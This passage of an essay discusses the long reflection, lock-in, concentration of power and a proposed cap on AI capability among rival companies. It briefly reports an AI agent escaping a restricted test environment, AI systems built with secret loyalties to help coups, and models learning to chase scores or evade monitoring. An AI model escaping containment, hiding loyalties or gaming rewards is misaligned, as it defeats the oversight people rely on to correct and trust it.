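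But MacAskill wants a sufficiently specified version of the waystation to guide decisions throughout the transition to superintelligence. Somebody would have to specify who makes the decisions, which arguments count as better, and which actions are too hard to reverse. The result would be a design for a whole society, and people could fight over it as bitterly as over any ideal. A group that wanted to launch probes to other stars this decade would have to wait, and the planners might see its leaders as a danger to everyone who will ever live. Popper expected repression to begin this way. People could treat a waystation, like Nozick's framework, as an end that excuses bad means.

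Viatopia is therefore more or less utopian depending on how people pursue it. A treaty on dangerous viruses is piecemeal engineering, even if the people who draft it hope it will lead to viatopia. Rebuilding every major institution to match a written description of viatopia would be utopian engineering.

### Ten thousand years of thinking

One proposal for viatopia is the long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what is valuable before doing anything it can't undo, such as settling other star systems. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill described it. He suggested a length of ten thousand years in one and perhaps a million in another. He favored patience because even Aristotle, who was brilliant and cared deeply about morality, defended slavery, and people today are probably making equally serious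 mistakes.

Ten thousand years is a short delay if humanity lasts a billion years. In proportion, it is like spending seven hours of an eighty-year life on choosing a career. But it is also about 400 generations, and Popper held that no generation may be sacrificed for later ones. These generations would be rich and safe, so "sacrifice" may be too strong, but they would still have to give up some things they might badly want, such as leaving the solar system.

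MacAskill called it reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, even though he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral facts to find. He wanted AI systems to supply arguments while people kept the final judgement, or handed it over very gradually. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a current version of this dispute in *Being Against Handoverism*, where handoverism is the plan to let AI systems take charge. Mowshowitz dislikes the plan, but he thinks the known alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence at all.

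In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, in which existential risk is low and stays low, then undertake the long reflection, and finally achieve its long-term potential. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy that potential through extinction, permanent collapse or a permanent dystopia.

*What is existential security* quotes Ord's calculation of how safe people would need to be. At a constant 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 per cent but fell by a tenth every century, there would be a better than 90 per cent chance that the catastrophe never happened. To achieve this, people would have to keep making their arrangements safer, not just preserve a safe one.

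### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, argued that societies make irreversible changes all the time without anyone deciding to. When millions of people bought cars, for example, cities were rebuilt around them, and undoing that would now be extremely expensive. To prevent such changes for centuries, an authority would have to control far more than weapons and laboratories, and Hanson thinks it could fairly be called a "world government". He also expects that people would grow used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

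Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, raised a related problem in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. People might need a global government to remove existential risk, and creating one would be a momentous choice that they would have to make before the period of reflection began.

Hanson criticizes something broader than what Ord proposed. Ord wanted people to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before each bold, irreversible step. He guessed that security would require only the few binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Cities could keep changing under those rules. But somebody would still have to decide which steps count as irreversible. Cheap AI companions might change people's values more than a space probe would, and a treaty on bold steps might not cover them.

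The debate continued on the forum page *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, where one commenter agreed that the long reflection sounds dystopian but thought it better than extinction or unrestrained competition among digital minds. Someone who is evidently Hanson replied that he would prefer such competition to a reflection that never ended. This part of the disagreement is about values, so better forecasts would not settle it.

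Another commenter noted that the reflection would take centuries, while most people expect advanced AI within a century or two. This is the most practical objection, because within ten years companies may make the decision that people would still be thinking about. People can at least try to make the early decisions in ways that leave later ones open.

More time to think may not produce better answers. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting material progress could weaken people's ability to reason and make moral progress. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, don't realise how bad, and first need a long process of fixing their own flaws, which might not succeed. If that is right, prolonged debate could make people more confident in their mistakes.

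### How easily could a good future fall short?

Waiting is more valuable if a future that looks wonderful could still miss most of what matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that it could in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the *Better Futures* series. They compare futures with one at the 99.99th percentile, where things have gone exceptionally well. They call a future with at least 90 per cent of that value a eutopia, and one with at least half a mostly-great future.

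The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill then list ways even this world could go badly wrong. Its people might own digital minds that deserve rights. They might stay in one solar system when they could have created billions of times as many good lives, or fill the galaxy with blissful minds that have no friendships or projects. Whoever reached other stars first might keep them. The inhabitants might not notice any of these mistakes.

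One way to model this fragility is to treat the value of a future as the product of many factors. If a society scores 90 per cent on each of ten factors, the product is only about 35 per cent, so the society is not even mostly great. If it scores 100 per cent on nine factors and 10 per cent on the last, the product is 10 per cent. Averaging the factors would instead give 90 and 91 per cent. The conclusion depends heavily on whether a failure in one area spoils the others. Slavery seems to spoil a society's art and prosperity, but it is less clear that a happy world of a hundred billion people loses most of its value because a larger one was possible.

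Moorhouse and MacAskill define these quantities with gambles, which makes the claim easier to test. A eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a gamble with equal chances of eutopia and near-term extinction is better than having the other future for certain. So if the common-sense utopia is worth only 10 per cent of a eutopia, it would be better to swap it for an 11 per cent chance of eutopia and an 89 per cent chance of extinction. Many people would find that absurd, and they can reasonably conclude that the common-sense utopia is worth much more than 10 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious.

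A narrow target is not always hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. People might likewise agree on what is good and aim for it.

The essay doubts that such agreement will come by itself. People now agree about health and wealth largely because both help with almost any goal, and they may disagree more once they have plenty of each. Social pressure also hides disagreement. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy after years of pressure from the US government. People have also done little moral reflection, and their views may move much further apart as they do more.

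According to the essay, trade is a more likely route to a mostly-great future. Suppose one group gets 90 units of value from controlling the Earth and 10 from distant galaxies, while another gets 10 from the Earth and 90 from the galaxies. If they split both equally, each group gets 50. If each takes what it cares about most, each gets 90. But trade does much less for groups that want the same thing, and a group can gain by threatening to do something its neighbours hate. So somebody must again be strong enough to protect good trades from theft and threats.

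MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments in this essay led him to raise that to between 5 and 10 per cent. These estimates are more judgement than measurement, but they explain why he wants people to keep looking for something better than the first pleasant future they could have.

### Open options and firm protection

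According to MacAskill, viatopia has to keep many futures possible and also be hard to overturn. These requirements are in tension, because a rule that stops people from wrecking the society can also stop them from improving it.

Imagine that nine delegates decide whether to change viatopia's founding rules. Each votes independently, with a 70 per cent chance of supporting a good change and a 40 per cent chance of supporting a harmful one.

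| Votes needed | Chance that a good change passes | Chance that a harmful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 8 of 9 | 20% | 0.4% |

If somebody proposes one harmful change every 25 years, at least one will almost certainly pass under a simple majority within a thousand years. Under the stricter rule, the chance is about 14 per cent. The stricter rule also blocks most good changes at first, but their supporters can try again. If they try every 25 years, they will need about five attempts on average, a delay of about a century. That delay may be acceptable to a society that hopes to last for millions of years.

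The tradeoff is fair only because each new set of delegates judges proposals afresh. If the same delegates voted every time and never changed their minds, a good change that failed once would always fail, so the stricter rule would permanently block 80 per cent of good changes.

Advanced AI could make lock-in possible, meaning that institutions or values become extremely hard to change for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that institutions run by AI systems could pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human rulers find this difficult because they die and their successors want different things. Spain, for example, had a democratic constitution three years after the dictator Francisco Franco died.

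An institution run by AI systems could avoid these problems. Its founders could record their values in a digital mind that understands them, instead of a written text that later officials can reinterpret. They could keep many copies in different places and use error correction to repair any that changed. Officials could consult an original copy on new questions and test each new AI system against it for drift. If the institution had no strong rivals, hardly anything could then remove it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what technology would allow, and do not claim that anyone would do it.

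The same tools could protect elections and free debate. Locking in one narrow rule, such as a ban on abolishing elections, might preserve more options for the future than it removes. But even a narrow rule needs an enforcer strong enough to defeat everyone who wants to break it.

### Why safety can concentrate power

The search for safety can lead to central control. Suppose each of 10,000 laboratories has a one-in-a-million chance each year of making something that ends civilisation. The total risk is about 1 per cent a year, or 63 per cent a century. To reduce it to 1 per cent a century, the starting point in Ord's example, people could make every laboratory a hundred times safer or close all but 100 of them. Closures are much easier to check, but they leave very few people in control of the most dangerous technology.

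In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a few people could exploit such a position. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others then use in the army or the government. A small group could also have sole access to the AI systems best at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

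Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, an attempt by hardliners to take power in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because commandos would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI soldiers instructed to obey the plotters would have stormed it. Davidson and colleagues proposed that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. Sharing capabilities conflicts with a safety plan that relies on having few laboratories. People could instead let several independent bodies inspect each of the 100 remaining laboratories, but this would slow decisions and create more chances for secrets to leak.

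### Longtermism and the enormous prize

Many supporters of these ideas are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former supporter, attacked the view in *Against Longtermism* (2021) as a dangerous form of utopianism. If the future could hold a vast number of happy people, almost any harm today can look small. For example, if 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. Torres feared that someone who believed this might accept mass surveillance or a pre-emptive war to protect that future.

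Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were more concerned about who makes the decisions. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that a "techno-utopian approach" had shaped the study of existential risk. If losing humanity's potential counts as a catastrophe, and that potential means a vast, technologically advanced civilisation, then even a modest, contented society on Earth could count as a catastrophe. Most people have never agreed to this standard. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of human extinction from this ideal, and to give the public more say in which risks to take.

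Longtermists have several replies. People can worry about extinction without believing in a utopia, since a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to about 80 million deaths on average. Ord warned his readers against fanaticism and against taking irreversible actions alone. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when doing so would bring about the best outcome. Viatopia also answers part of Cremer and Kemp's complaint, because it does not assume that the goal is an interstellar civilisation.

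These replies show that longtermism doesn't require its supporters to do terrible things, but not that it will restrain a supporter who trusts the arithmetic more than the warnings. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded longtermist projects, was asked in 2022 about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. With some caveats, he said he would play, and keep playing. After ten rounds the expected number of Earths is about 1.2, but the chance that anything is left is 0.12 per cent. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Nobody can show that his philosophy caused the fraud, since many people without such a philosophy commit fraud too. But his answer is a good reason for longtermists to want firm rules about what nobody may do for the sake of the future, and outsiders who can enforce them.

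### One developer acting alone

The ends-and-means objection is most pressing for a company that believes it is about to build superintelligence first. Some AI researchers have suggested that such a company should use its lead for a "pivotal act", a single action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous system. For example, it might disable its rivals' computer chips. The company's staff could sincerely believe they were saving the world.

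Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) against plans for one AI company to shut down its rivals by force. He thought such plans do harm long before anyone carries them out. Rivals who learn of the plan have a reason to race harder or strike first. The plan also damages trust inside the company, because people who are ready to use force against outsiders may be ready to use it against colleagues. Even if somebody has to stop dangerous projects, one company need not do it alone. It could demonstrate the danger publicly and help governments act.

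Supporters of a pivotal act answer that governments may be too slow. They could be right, but several companies may each be deciding whether to act. If ten of them each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that they must, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. Nick Bostrom and colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. A company that acted would also have to give up its power afterwards, and once it had defeated all its rivals, nobody could force it to.

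### An agreement among rivals

Companies could instead agree to limit the competition. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the American company OpenAI, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

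This is close to piecemeal engineering. It deals with one danger, proceeds in steps that people can revise, and doesn't require a picture of the final society. It also addresses the problem that a careful company may lose to a careless one. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and reported that the pause put it at a real disadvantage against competitors.

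However, Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to companies that broke it.

Even measuring progress is difficult. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of its rival Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists some of the figures he used. "Loss" is another way of expressing perplexity,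 and a lower loss means better prediction.

| OpenAI model | Loss after the first stage | Score for overall capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure. He said a limit on the first stage would push them to rely more on the second, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several safeguards, including testing whether models can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, placing outside auditors inside companies, and waiting before using a new model to help build its successor.

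An agreement among American companies would not bind their foreign competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies delayed their releases by six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months for new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore thinks a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than many people expect. That is encouraging for a short delay, but a longer one would give Chinese companies more time to develop their own methods.

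The companies would also have to keep their promises to one another. Suppose a company could gain 10 billion dollars by secretly passing the limit, and would keep the money even if inspectors caught it. If the inspectors had a 40 per cent chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed 25 billion dollars for cheating to lose money on average. If auditors inside the company raised that chance to 80 per cent, the penalty would only have to exceed 12.5 billion. Companies can invite auditors in without a government's help, but it would take a government to collect a fine of that size from a company that refused to pay.
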